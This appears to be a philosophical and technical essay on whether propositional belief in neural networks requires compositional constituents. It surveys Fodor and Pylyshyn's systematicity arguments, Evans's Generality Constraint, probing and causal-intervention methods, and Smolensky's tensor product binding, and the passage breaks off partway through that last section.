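# Compositional structure as a condition for propositional belief in neural networks

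## Beliefs, propositions and representations with parts

A representation has compositional structure when it has meaningful parts whose meanings and arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. The usual example is the sentence "John loves Mary", which contains a name for John, a name for Mary and a verb, each of which appears in many other sentences. Philosophers disagree about whether a mind needs inner states with this structure to believe that John loves Mary. One camp holds that thinking takes place in an inner "language of thought", an old idea that the philosopher Jerry Fodor revived in 1975. Another holds that belief is a matter of how a creature tends to act and respond, regardless of its internal structure. Artificial neural networks make this disagreement more pressing, because their inner states are long lists of numbers with no visible words or grammar, yet some of these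 networks hold conversations, answer factual questions and write proofs.

### Propositions and attitudes

Philosophers call what a person believes a *proposition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions defines them as the objects that different people's attitudes can share, and as the primary bearers of truth and falsity. An English speaker who says "snow is white" and a German speaker who says "Schnee ist weiss" assert the same proposition. A *propositional attitude* is a state, such as belief, desire, hope or doubt, that someone has towards a proposition. The encyclopedia's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Ahmed, who hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else may doubt the same proposition.

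An example from Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, shows why interpreting an AI system requires identifying both the proposition it represents and its attitude toward that proposition. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active in a system, it could be representing *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*, and a list of active concepts does not settle which. Knowing the proposition is not enough either. A system that represents the outbreak of a war may believe the war has happened, may have it as a goal, or may merely be supposing it to work out what would follow.

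Philosophers also disagree about whether propositions themselves have parts. Some hold that propositions are structured and composed of concepts, and others that a proposition is the set of possible worlds (complete ways things could have been) in which it is true. The possible-worlds view has an awkward consequence for mathematics. Since "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are both true in every possible world, they express the same proposition, so anyone who believes one believes the other. Robert Stalnaker, who defends the view, answers that mathematical beliefs are really beliefs about sentences, but few philosophers have accepted this answer. The argument over neural networks does not depend on settling this dispute, because it concerns the states that have propositions as their content.

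Beliefs also differ in whether they are active. In an example from the encyclopedia's entry on belief, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought crosses his mind only now and then. He has the belief *occurrently* when it does, and *dispositionally* the rest of the time, when the right circumstances would call it up. Chalmers applies the distinction to neural networks. Occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, the momentary levels of activity in the network, and dispositional attitudes would be in the weights, the lasting strengths of its connections. If a network believes that Paris is the capital of France, the belief would be stored in the weights and become active when the network receives some input about France. An experiment on activations therefore provides direct evidence about the occurrent belief but only indirect evidence about the stored one.

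### Vehicles, contents and constituents

The word "red" printed in black ink represents a colour it does not have. Philosophers distinguish the *vehicle* of a representation, here the ink marks, from its *content*, which is what it represents, here the colour red. In a brain or a network, the vehicle is a physical or computational state, such as a pattern of activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who study neural networks often conflate the two under the word "feature", which sometimes means a component of the network and sometimes a thing in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge.

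The distinction matters because a representation without parts may have a content with parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn grant this in a footnote to *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the best-known attack on neural networks as models of the mind. They say both sides can accept that the thought that P and Q has the thought that P among its parts, and still disagree about whether the mental representation has any inner structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an organism with two detectors. One enters state alpha when P is true, and the other enters state beta when P and Q are both true. Beta is correct only if P is true, but alpha is not part of beta, and the two states have nothing in common beyond what they indicate. Conceivably, all of a creature's beliefs could be unstructured states like these.

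Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate the contrast with two toy machines that infer "A" from "A and B". The *classical* machine writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form "P&Q" appears there, it writes the expression in the place of P. The symbol "A&B" contains the symbol "A" as a part. The *connectionist* machine is a small neural network in which a node labeled "A&B" is connected to a node labeled "A", so that when activity rises in the first, it rises in the second. Although the label "A&B" has parts, the node does not, and swapping the labels would not change how the network runs. Similarly, describing a modern network's state in English is no evidence that the state itself has grammatical structure.

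A part of a vehicle is a *constituent* if it has its own meaning, can recur in other representations, and makes the same contribution to each of them. "Ran and Mary" is part of the sentence "John ran and Mary jumped", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* notes, it has no interpretation and so is not a constituent. "Kicked" and "bucket" recur in many sentences, but they do not contribute their ordinary meanings to the idiom "kicked the bucket". Fodor and Pylyshyn require only *approximately* the same contribution, and they do not say how much variation is too much.

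*Compositionality* is the principle that the meanings of the constituents and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* observes that "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" have the same constituents but different meanings. A compositional representation need not resemble a sentence. A map, for example, has meaningful parts, such as a river and a mountain, that a cartographer can rearrange to depict a different landscape. But maps seem to lack logical structure, since the negation of a map is not a map. A picture of a red dog also divides into parts differently from a sentence, because the same patch represents both the redness and the dog's shape.

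Neural networks plainly have representations spread over many units, but it is easy to confuse those units with constituents. A representation can have many physical parts and still be semantically simple. A population of units may jointly represent cats even though no unit represents anything by itself, just as no letter in the word "cat" means anything about cats.

The case is harder when the smaller pieces have meanings, as when the pattern for *cup* includes a piece for *has a handle*. Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this piece is a constituent of *cup*. They compare it to a definition. The phrase "is an unmarried man" may define "is a bachelor", but it is not part of that expression. The comparison can be challenged where the handle units are active as part of the cup pattern. But a successful challenge would show only that the concept *cup* has parts. It would not settle whether *cup*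 is itself part of the state that represents the cup as being on the table, which is the question that matters for beliefs.

### Inside a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. An algorithm trains the network on millions or billions of examples, without anyone writing rules into it. The algorithm repeatedly measures how far the network's output is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

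The activity of a group of units at any moment can be written as a list of numbers, called an *activation vector*. For three units, it might be (0.2, −1.1, 0.7). Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so they can describe directions in that space. A *feature*, in the vehicle sense, is a direction or pattern in the space that tracks something interpretable. Many interpretability researchers look for features that correspond to concepts. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified in different contexts. This definition includes reuse, which is one of the conditions on constituents, but it does not require the unit to be part of a larger state that can be true or false.

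Language models are networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes it roughly as follows. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. It then revises these vectors layer by layer, mainly through *attention*. For each token, the layer computes how relevant other tokens are and mixes in information from them in proportion to their relevance. In a model that predicts the next token, attention can draw only on earlier tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, and different heads can track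 different relations, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The model uses the final vectors to calculate a probability for each possible next token.

After a few layers in this design, the vector at the token "John" depends on the words before it. "John" at the end of "Mary loves John" therefore has a different vector from "John" at the end of "Bill hates John", and the model has no single vector for John that it reuses unchanged. The model could still meet the condition that a constituent make the same contribution everywhere if these vectors share a stable component for John, but only experiments can show whether they do.

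### Probes and causal interventions

The simplest experiment uses a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a piece of information from activation vectors. Millière and Buckner use the example of grammatical number. The researcher collects activation vectors from sentences whose subjects are known to be singular or plural. In the common linear case, the probe learns a list of weights **w** and a constant *b*, and classifies a vector **h** as plural when **w · h** + *b* is above zero. If it accurately classifies sentences that were not in its training data, the vectors carry information about number.

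That result is a correlation, and it can mislead. The probe may be detecting a different property. *Beyond Decodability* (2026), for example, describes a probe for grammatical category that could succeed just because the activations identify the word, and particular words tend to belong to particular categories. Or the information may be present but have no effect on what the network does.

Researchers use a *causal intervention* to test whether an internal state affects a model's behaviour. They change the state and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damages its ability to make verbs agree with their subjects, which means the model had been relying on that information.

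Probing and intervening on the same activations can give opposite results. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could recover the count very accurately from the tokens for the objects, but replacing the activations there no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement flipped the answer, although probes found little information about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a milder mismatch in a language model that judged factual statements. The study broke the activations into features and ranked each feature twice, by how heavily a probe relied on it and by how strongly a small change to it shifted the model's choice between "true" and "false". Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's choice, though a smaller set influenced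 both.

Interventions are not conclusive either, because replacing an activation shows that it matters without showing what information it carries. Barez and colleagues also warn that an experiment may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for evidence both that a state carries the information and that the system uses it. They add that a real representation can be wrong, which suggests a stricter test. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and the probe classifies its internal state as plural. If shifting the state towards "singular" corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. The test presupposes a standard for what the state is supposed to track. On the theories they survey, that standard comes from the learning process that selected the state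 for its role.

Showing that a representation has constituents takes still more evidence. Decoding "John", "loves" and "Mary" from an activation vector does not establish that the representation is made of those parts. A researcher would also need evidence that the same vehicle for John recurs when the model processes other sentences about him, that the model uses it in the same way there, and that something in the state marks John as the one who loves.

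### Three separate questions

Much of the literature conflates three questions: whether belief requires representations with parts, whether logical reasoning requires them, and whether trained networks have them. Experiments can answer the last question, but the first two depend largely on what belief and reasoning are, which probes cannot determine.

Showing that a language model's representations have constituents would not show that the model believes anything. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarises the representationalist view of belief, the one most favourable to inner structure, as the view that to believe that P is to have a vehicle with the content P and the appropriate causal powers. A structured state that never guided an answer or an inference would lack those powers. Finding no constituents would show that the model lacks beliefs only if beliefs need constituents, and the example of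 the organism with alpha and beta states is meant to cast doubt on that assumption.

Fodor and Pylyshyn treat structured representations and processes that respond to structure as separate requirements. A system whose symbols have parts but whose operations ignore them does not qualify as classical, so a network could have constituents and still not reason by logical form. Fodor and Pylyshyn's toy network has no constituents, yet it makes a valid step from "A and B" to "A". It does so through one particular connection, which doesn't help it get from "C and D" to "C". Whether the step counts as logic depends on whether logic requires *content-independent inference*, which works the same way whatever the premises are about.

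One can therefore consistently hold that an animal or a network can have beliefs through unstructured states but cannot reason logically without structured ones. Some philosophers would reject this combination, but they need extra premises to do so. On the more demanding accounts of reasoning that Millière and Buckner describe, to reason is to revise one's beliefs in light of other beliefs, so a system without beliefs cannot reason, however orderly its computations. Those who think belief requires states with constituents rely on the premise that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

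## The argument that thought needs reusable parts, 1975 to 1988

The premise that thoughts recombine entered the dispute from two sources. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Jerry Fodor argued that thinking is a kind of computation and therefore needs an inner medium of representation. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the British philosopher Gareth Evans asked what someone must know to have a thought, and made recombination a condition of having one. In 1988, Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn used recombination to argue against neural networks.

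### Fodor's inner language and Evans's constraint

Fodor began with the explanations that psychologists already gave. In a typical model of decision-making, a person represents the available actions, works out their likely consequences and ranks them. Fodor argued that the only remotely plausible models of such processes are computational, and that computation needs a system of representations to operate on. He also argued that this system could not be English or any other public language. Infants and animals perceive and learn without one, and a child learning what "is a tree" means must already have some medium for framing guesses about its meaning.

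This reasoning supports inner representations more directly than it supports sentence-like ones. In *The Structure of Thoughts*, Lievers objects that Fodor assumes the sentences of the inner language have the form of Gottlob Frege's predicate logic, in which names combine with predicates. Lievers thinks that, at least at the outset, the thought corresponding to a sentence could have no structure, or a far more complicated one.

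Evans gave a reason for thinking that thoughts have parts. His *Generality Constraint* holds that if a thinker can have the thought that *a* is F, then the thinker has "the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G", where G is any property the thinker has a conception of. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that this wording varies only the predicate, but that Evans elsewhere varies the subject too. He places the thought that *a* is F where two series cross. One series is *a* is F, *b* is F, *c* is F, and the other is *a* is F, *a* is G, *a* is H. Someone who can think of John, Mary and Bill, and who has the concepts of being tall, happy, asleep and French, should therefore be able to think all twelve combinations.

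Evans limited the constraint to predicates of a suitable category for the subject, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought only approximates.

*A Technical Philosopher*, a review of Evans's book in the London Review of Books, explains that for Evans thoughts are exercises of structured systems of abilities, not sentences or symbols in the brain. Someone who thinks that John is happy and later that John is tall exercises the same ability to think of John both times. Evans therefore requires structure in what a thinker can do, without requiring sentences in the head. To conclude that thoughts have inner constituents, one has to add that only a system with recurring inner vehicles could have abilities organised in this way.

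The reviewer doubts that anyone can specify these abilities. Saying that a person has an idea of "that eagle" is informative only if the idea is more than whatever enables the person to think that the eagle is old, that it is flying in circles, and so on. Otherwise, appealing to abilities only restates the fact that people who can think one such thought can think related ones, and does not explain it.

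Evans justified the constraint by holding that knowing what it would be for "*a* is F" to be true results from two pieces of knowledge, an idea of the object and a concept of the property. He thought the idea of the object had to include a grasp of what fundamentally distinguishes it from every other object. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke found that too demanding and offered a less demanding justification, which Lievers sets out. A person who can think that *a* is F knows what it is for something to be *a*, what it is for something to be F, and what combining the two concepts amounts to. If the person also has the concept *b*, they need nothing more to know what it would be for *b* to be F. This argument derives recombination partly from the premise that the contents of thoughts are complexes of concepts. It does not show that the vehicles carrying those contents have any structure.

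### What makes an architecture classical

Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote when "connectionism", the movement to model the mind with neural networks, was attracting many psychologists and philosophers. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, connectionists and classical theorists both think that minds have states that represent the world, and both accept that brains are networks of neurons. They disagree about how the representing states relate to one another. Connectionists hold that the only basic relation between two such states is causal, with one exciting or inhibiting the other. Classical theorists add structural relations, above all the relation of part to whole.

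Two claims define a classical architecture:

1. Mental representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics. Some are simple and others complex. The complex ones have constituents, which may be simple or complex in turn, and the content of a complex representation depends on the contents of its constituents and on how they are arranged.
2. Mental processes respond to this structure. An operation applies to every representation of a given form and turns it into a representation of another given form.

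Fodor and Pylyshyn mean these claims literally, as claims about physical states. Let *F* be the mapping from each expression to the brain state that carries it. There must then be a physical relation *R* such that, for any expressions P and Q,

*F*(P&Q) = *R*(*F*(P), *F*(Q)).

Applying this twice to "(A&B)&C" gives *R*(*R*(*F*(A), *F*(B)), *F*(C)), so the same relation joins A to B and "A&B" to C. The relation need not be closeness in space, since an ordinary computer may scatter neighbouring symbols in an expression across its memory. But the physical states and the relation between them must cause the system's behaviour.

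The two toy machines from the previous section differ on both claims. The tape machine's rule depends only on the form of an expression, so the same rule also takes it from "(A or B or C) & (D or E or F)" to "(A or B or C)". The network gets from "A and B" to "A" through a single link, so it needs another node and another link for each new conjunction. Replacing each node with a pattern over many units would not help, because the patterns would still be related only by cause and effect. The machines also differ in why they make the step. The tape machine makes it because of how the premise is put together, whereas training typically creates the network's link because the two nodes tended to be active together or because the activity of both was correlated with some feedback signal.

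The classical picture was attractive because it explained how a physical process could also be a rational one. "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" entails "Mary went to the store", which is one of its parts. A rule for detaching one side of an "and" refers only to the sentence's form, so a machine can apply it, and it never leads from a truth to a falsehood. The rule could not apply in a language that expressed the whole conjunction with a single unstructured word. English fits the picture imperfectly, since "John and Mary are friends" does not entail "John are friends". Fodor and Pylyshyn take such cases to show either that English is not the language of thought or that the connection between form and meaning is subtler in the language of thought than in standard logic.

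### Productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn give four arguments that human minds are classical. The oldest, familiar from Noam Chomsky's work in linguistics, concerns *productivity*, the capacity to have indefinitely many thoughts. They argue that people have this capacity despite having finite resources, and that finite resources can produce indefinitely many representations only by building complex ones out of simpler ones, with rules that can apply again to their own results. They conclude that mental representations have constituents.

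The capacity to have infinitely many thoughts is an idealisation, since nobody lives long enough to have them all, and a critic can refuse to grant it. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, refused. They cited the sentence "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is grammatical but almost impossible to follow, as evidence that people are poor at processing embedded clauses. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about Jack's house, with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", so embedding itself is not the obstacle. They also argued that people often do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that they are limited by short-term memory rather than by their knowledge of the language.

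The reply is reasonable, but one can still reject the idealisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn acknowledge this and move on to an argument that does not assume unlimited capacity.

### Systematicity as an inference to the best explanation

*Systematicity* is the property that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. The argument from it has the following steps:

1. People who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same goes for thoughts in general.
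2. This regularity calls for an explanation.
3. If the representations of the two thoughts have the same constituents, the regularity is what one would expect.
4. No other explanation is available.
5. Therefore, mental representations have constituents.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step with an observation about language. Someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like this. If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, thought has no such gaps either.

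Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals that lack language. An animal with an unsystematic mind might learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but be unable to learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They are "prepared to bet" that such animals are rare. They cite no experiments to support this, and other philosophers doubt that animals can recombine their thoughts so freely.

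The conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, so it could be false even if the first three steps are true. Fodor and Pylyshyn say of rival explanations only that "there don't seem to be any others on offer". They also admit that an engineer could give a network a node for "*b* loves *a*" whenever it had one for "*a* loves *b*". The resulting network would be systematic without having constituents. They object that such a policy stipulates the regularity, whereas a theory of the mind must identify the mechanism that makes naturally occurring minds systematic. A learning process that reliably produced systematic networks from ordinary experience would therefore be a serious rival explanation, even if the networks' states had no constituents.

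How much constituents explain is also in doubt. A grammar could sort noun phrases into those that can be subjects, such as "John", and those that can be objects, such as "the girl". A mind using that grammar would represent "John loves the girl" with constituents but be unable to represent the reverse. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that children never treat noun phrases in subject position as differing in structure from those in object position. But this is a finding about children that having constituents does not guarantee. The classical explanation therefore also needs an extra assumption, that the same constituents can fill both positions, although this is more natural than a separate stipulation for every pair of nodes.

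The first step also needs to be stated more exactly. When Fodor introduced systematicity in 1987, he tied the ability to understand some sentences to the ability to understand "many of the others". Clapp and Duhau argue that such formulations, like Evans's constraint, leave open what counts as an ability, what it is to entertain a thought, and how many recombinations a thinker must manage. People may not be able to manage every grammatical recombination. If one or two are enough, a network with a few suitably paired nodes will pass, and the argument will no longer count against networks. The argument needs a standard that people meet and that unstructured systems would meet only by luck or design.

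Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, identify a common misreading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Many researchers present their tests of recombination in neural networks as answers to the challenge, but the tests measure systematic behaviour, while the argument's conclusion is about representations. A network that passes such a test shows the regularity described in the argument's first step, but its explanation remains open. As Vegner and colleagues see it, meeting the challenge would require showing that a model behaves systematically without having systematic representations.

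### Compositionality and inference

When the ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think another, the two thoughts are also related in meaning. The ability to think that John loves the girl comes with the ability to think that the girl loves John, but it has no special connection with the ability to think that quarks are made of gluons. Shared constituents explain this only if they mean the same thing in both thoughts. If "loves" meant one thing with John as its subject and something unrelated with the girl as its subject, understanding one sentence would not help a person understand the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that, to the extent that thought is systematic, mental representations are compositional as well as structured.

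Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from entailment. A brown cow is brown, a red square is red, and a child prodigy is a child. The obvious explanation is that "brown" is a constituent of "brown cow" and means the same thing there as it does alone.

The connectionist Paul Smolensky had suggested that the representation of coffee varies with context, so that coffee in a can and coffee in a man have only a family resemblance. Fodor and Pylyshyn respond with the inference that if turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. The inference is valid because "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. A merely similar relation is not enough. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about the speed of turtles, even though both relations are transitive. The example helps clarify their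 requirement that a constituent make "approximately" the same contribution everywhere, since any variation they allow must be too small to invalidate inferences like the first one.

Their remaining argument concerns *inferential coherence*, the tendency of minds to handle logically similar inferences in similar ways. They argue that people who can infer P from "P and Q" can also infer it from "P and Q and R", and that a single operation on a shared logical form would explain why. They conclude that mental representations have logical form and that mental processes respond to it. A network, by contrast, could just as easily simplify statements with one, three or five conjuncts but not those with two, four or six, or simplify only the premises it had acquired on a particular day of the week.

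Fodor and Pylyshyn call it a truism, given the classical view, that no mind has gaps like these, and they offer no experimental evidence. They allow that a longer premise may make an inference harder, but they do not consider whether its subject matter might too. Their claim is secure for inferences as easy as getting from "A and B" to "A", but much less so for inferences that people often get wrong. Productivity and systematicity concern which thoughts a mind can have, while inferential coherence concerns how it reasons, so the case for constituents would largely survive a finding that people do not reason by logical form.

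### Why features are not constituents

Connectionists could respond that their representations do have meaningful parts. Many of them treated a concept as a pattern over *microfeatures*, small features such as *has a handle*, which might belong to the pattern for *cup*. Fodor and Pylyshyn deny that this makes *has a handle* a constituent of *cup*, because they think the response confuses two relations. If every cup has a handle, the class of cups falls within the class of things with handles. That relation holds between the things the two predicates apply to, and it could hold in a language where "cup" and "has-a-handle" were both single, unstructured words. The other relation holds between a representation and its parts. "Mary" is literally a piece of the sentence "John loves Mary", so nobody can write the sentence without writing the name.

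A theorist can treat the concept *cup* as basic or define it by features such as *has a handle*. Either way, the theorist still has to explain how *cup* combines with other concepts to form a thought.

One proposal at the time was to build the roles into the features. The belief that John loves Mary would be the set {John-agent, loves, Mary-patient}, where the agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one who is loved. "John-agent" names a single feature with no internal structure. Proponents hoped that subsets could serve as constituents, but some subsets don't correspond to any constituent of the sentence. The subset {loves, Mary-patient} matches the phrase "loves Mary", but {John-agent, Mary-patient} has no matching phrase.

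A worse problem appears when someone holds two beliefs at once. Suppose a person believes that John loves Mary and that Bill hates Sally. Putting the features together gives

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}.

Even if each verb has exactly one agent and one patient, this set fits four different pairs of beliefs:

- John loves Mary, and Bill hates Sally.
- John loves Sally, and Bill hates Mary.
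- Bill loves Mary, and John hates Sally.
- Bill loves Sally, and John hates Mary.

The features record that John is an agent and Mary a patient, but not which verb each belongs to. With *n* different verbs, *n* agents and *n* patients, there are *n*! ways to assign the agents to the verbs and *n*! ways to assign the patients, so there are (*n*!)² possible combinations: four for two verbs, 36 for three and 576 for four.

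More specific features, such as "John-agent-of-loving" and "Mary-patient-of-loving", can separate the four pairs above. A thousand names and a thousand verbs would require two million such features. The scheme still fails when a verb occurs twice, because the same features would represent both "John loves Mary and Bill loves Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill loves Mary".

Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore consider features that specify the whole situation, such as being the agent of a loving of Mary. This requires a separate feature for every combination of agent, verb and patient, which comes to a billion features for the same vocabulary. In effect, the system has one unstructured feature for each simple sentence. Longer sentences, with clauses inside clauses, would need their own features too, so the number of features approaches the number of sentences in the language. They quote the psychologist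 George Miller's estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe. Even then, some ambiguities would remain, because the features for John's loving Mary and Bill's hating Sally would be the same whether John loves Mary because Bill hates Sally or Bill hates Sally because John loves Mary.

The explosion stops if the features have parts, so that the feature for loving Mary contains a reusable element for loving and another for Mary. But then the system has constituents, and its designer has conceded that thought needs reusable parts. Leaving the features unstructured also leaves systematicity unexplained again. "John-agent" has no more in common with "John-patient" than with "has-a-handle", so a system that can represent John as loving someone need not be able to represent him as loved. Fodor and Pylyshyn wrote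 that nobody had indicated any other way for a network to get the effect of structured symbols. Within a few years, researchers proposed vector schemes designed to bind fillers to roles.

### The dilemma for networks

These arguments leave connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations lack constituents, the network may happen to be systematic, but its architecture does not explain why. If the representations have constituents and the network's processes respond to them, the network is a classical system built out of network parts, and connectionism is a theory of how brains *implement* classical thought.

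Fodor and Pylyshyn accept networks as implementations of symbol systems. They observe that a conventional computer manipulates symbols even though its circuits form a network in which excitation spreads among elements that switch at a threshold. In their view, connectionist models of the workings of the brain relate to psychology roughly as models of molecules relate to geology. The molecular work is worth doing, but it doesn't replace explanations in terms of rocks and rivers.

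Fodor and Pylyshyn mention two other options for connectionists. The first is to accept structured representations but hold that only association moves the mind from one to the next, as David Hume did in the eighteenth century. They answer that association is not sensitive to structure, so the structure would not help explain why thoughts follow one another sensibly. The second is to claim only that networks carry out some mental processes, such as statistical inference, and leave the rest to classical mechanisms.

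The dilemma depends heavily on what counts as "implementing" a classical system. It holds only if every network that explains systematicity satisfies both defining claims of the classical view, with physical parts that carry the contents and cause the behaviour. A network would escape the dilemma if its structure supported recombination but could not be divided into such parts. Nobody had a worked-out example in 1988, so the dilemma was strong, but it was a judgement about the proposals then available, not a proof that no network could succeed.

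### What the argument leaves open about belief

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that belief requires constituents. It is an inference from the fact that human minds are systematic to a conclusion about how they must work. Fodor and Pylyshyn think that there cannot be "punctate" minds, which could, for example, represent John as loving Mary but not Mary as loving John. They also think that a theory allowing for such minds would be profoundly wrong. But an inference about what best explains the minds we know does not establish that a punctate mind's representation of John as loving Mary would fail to be a belief.

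Evans's Generality Constraint would rule the creature out, since it is a condition on having the thought at all. But Evans required only structured abilities. An argument that belief requires constituents therefore also needs the claim that only a system with recurring inner parts could have those abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn support that claim by inference to the best explanation, so the combined argument can be no more certain than that inference, even if the Generality Constraint is a conceptual truth.

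Philosophers have also disagreed about whether the ordinary notion of belief carries any commitment about mechanism. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that everyday explanations of people by their beliefs and desires place no substantive constraints on the underlying architecture, so the success of connectionism would be no reason to conclude that people have no beliefs. *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* takes the opposite position, arguing from the commonsense scheme of thoughts, concepts and inference to a language of thought. If that argument is sound, evidence that a person or machine lacks a language of thought would also be evidence that it does not think in the ordinary sense.

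## How neural networks could hold structure, 1988 to 2003

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a neural network either fails to explain why thoughts recombine or is a classical system built from network parts. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky looked for a third option. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) describes a method for storing who did what to whom in a single pattern of activity, in which every unit can help to represent every word. Smolensky agreed with the classical camp that language has symbolic structure and that a theory of the mind must account for it. But he thought a network that merely ran a symbolic program would be as brittle as any other machine running it.

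### Binding by multiplication

Smolensky describes a structure as a set of roles and the fillers that occupy them. Each filler and each role has a vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector. The products form a grid of numbers, or matrix, called the *tensor product* of the two vectors and written **f** ⊗ **r**. The network represents a whole structure as the sum of the matrices for its bindings.

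Two filler units and two role units are enough to show how this works. Let

John = (1, 0), Mary = (0, 1), agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1),

and leave out the verb, since it is "loves" throughout. Each matrix has a row for each filler unit and a column for each role unit.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| John ⊗ agent | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mary ⊗ patient | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| **Sum: "John loves Mary"** | **(1, 0)** | **(0, 1)** |
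| Mary ⊗ agent | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| John ⊗ patient | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| **Sum: "Mary loves John"** | **(0, 1)** | **(1, 0)** |

To find the agent, the network multiplies each row by the agent vector, number by number, and adds up the products. For "John loves Mary", the top row gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the bottom row gives 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so the result is (1, 0), the vector for John. The same steps applied to "Mary loves John" give (0, 1), the vector for Mary. If the network simply added the fillers together, both sentences would have the same representation, because John + Mary is (1, 1) in either order.

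Smolensky proves that a network can recover every filler exactly if each role has only one filler and the vectors for the roles in use are *linearly independent*, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The role vectors don't have to be at right angles, as agent and patient are here, but the simple readout is inaccurate if they aren't. Suppose patient is (0.6, 0.8) and everything else stays the same. The matrix for "John loves Mary" now has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and reading out the agent gives (1, 0.6), which is John + 0.6 Mary. Mary appears in the result because the two role vectors overlap. For role vectors of equal length, the size of this intrusion, relative to John's weight, is the cosine of the angle between them, here 0.6. The network can remove it by reading out with a vector whose product with agent is 1 and whose product with patient is 0. That vector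 is (1, −0.75), and it gives exactly (1, 0), which is John.

This scheme answers two of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaints about features such as "John-agent". John ⊗ agent and John ⊗ patient have something in common, since both are built from the same vector for John. The scheme also needs far fewer units than it would take to give each feature like "John-agent-of-loving" its own, because a role can itself be a tensor product, such as loving ⊗ agent. If each name and each verb is a pattern over 100 units, and two more units distinguish agents from patients, then 100 × 100 × 2 = 20,000 units can represent any of the two million combinations.

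Holding two beliefs at once is still a problem. Adding the matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" produces a matrix of four ones, and so does adding the matrices for "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". Smolensky points out the same confusion with letters, where storing the pairs *ab* and *cd* together by position gives the same result as storing *ad* and *cb*. The network can avoid this by binding each whole sentence to a further role, such as "first belief" or "second belief", before adding. But each level of nesting multiplies the number of units needed by the number of role units. With 100 filler units and 10 role units, one level takes 1,000 units and three levels take 100,000.

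### Is Mary still a part?

In the first version of the example, the matrix contains the filler vectors themselves. The left column of the matrix for "John loves Mary" is (1, 0), the vector for John, and the right column is (0, 1), the vector for Mary. In the matrix for "Mary loves John", the columns are swapped. Such a network is like a conventional computer with one memory register for the agent and another for the patient, and Smolensky calls such schemes register representations.

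With the overlapping roles, the columns for "John loves Mary" are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). Neither column is John's vector any longer, and Mary's contribution is spread over both. In a larger network with fully distributed vectors, every number in the matrix may mix contributions from every filler.

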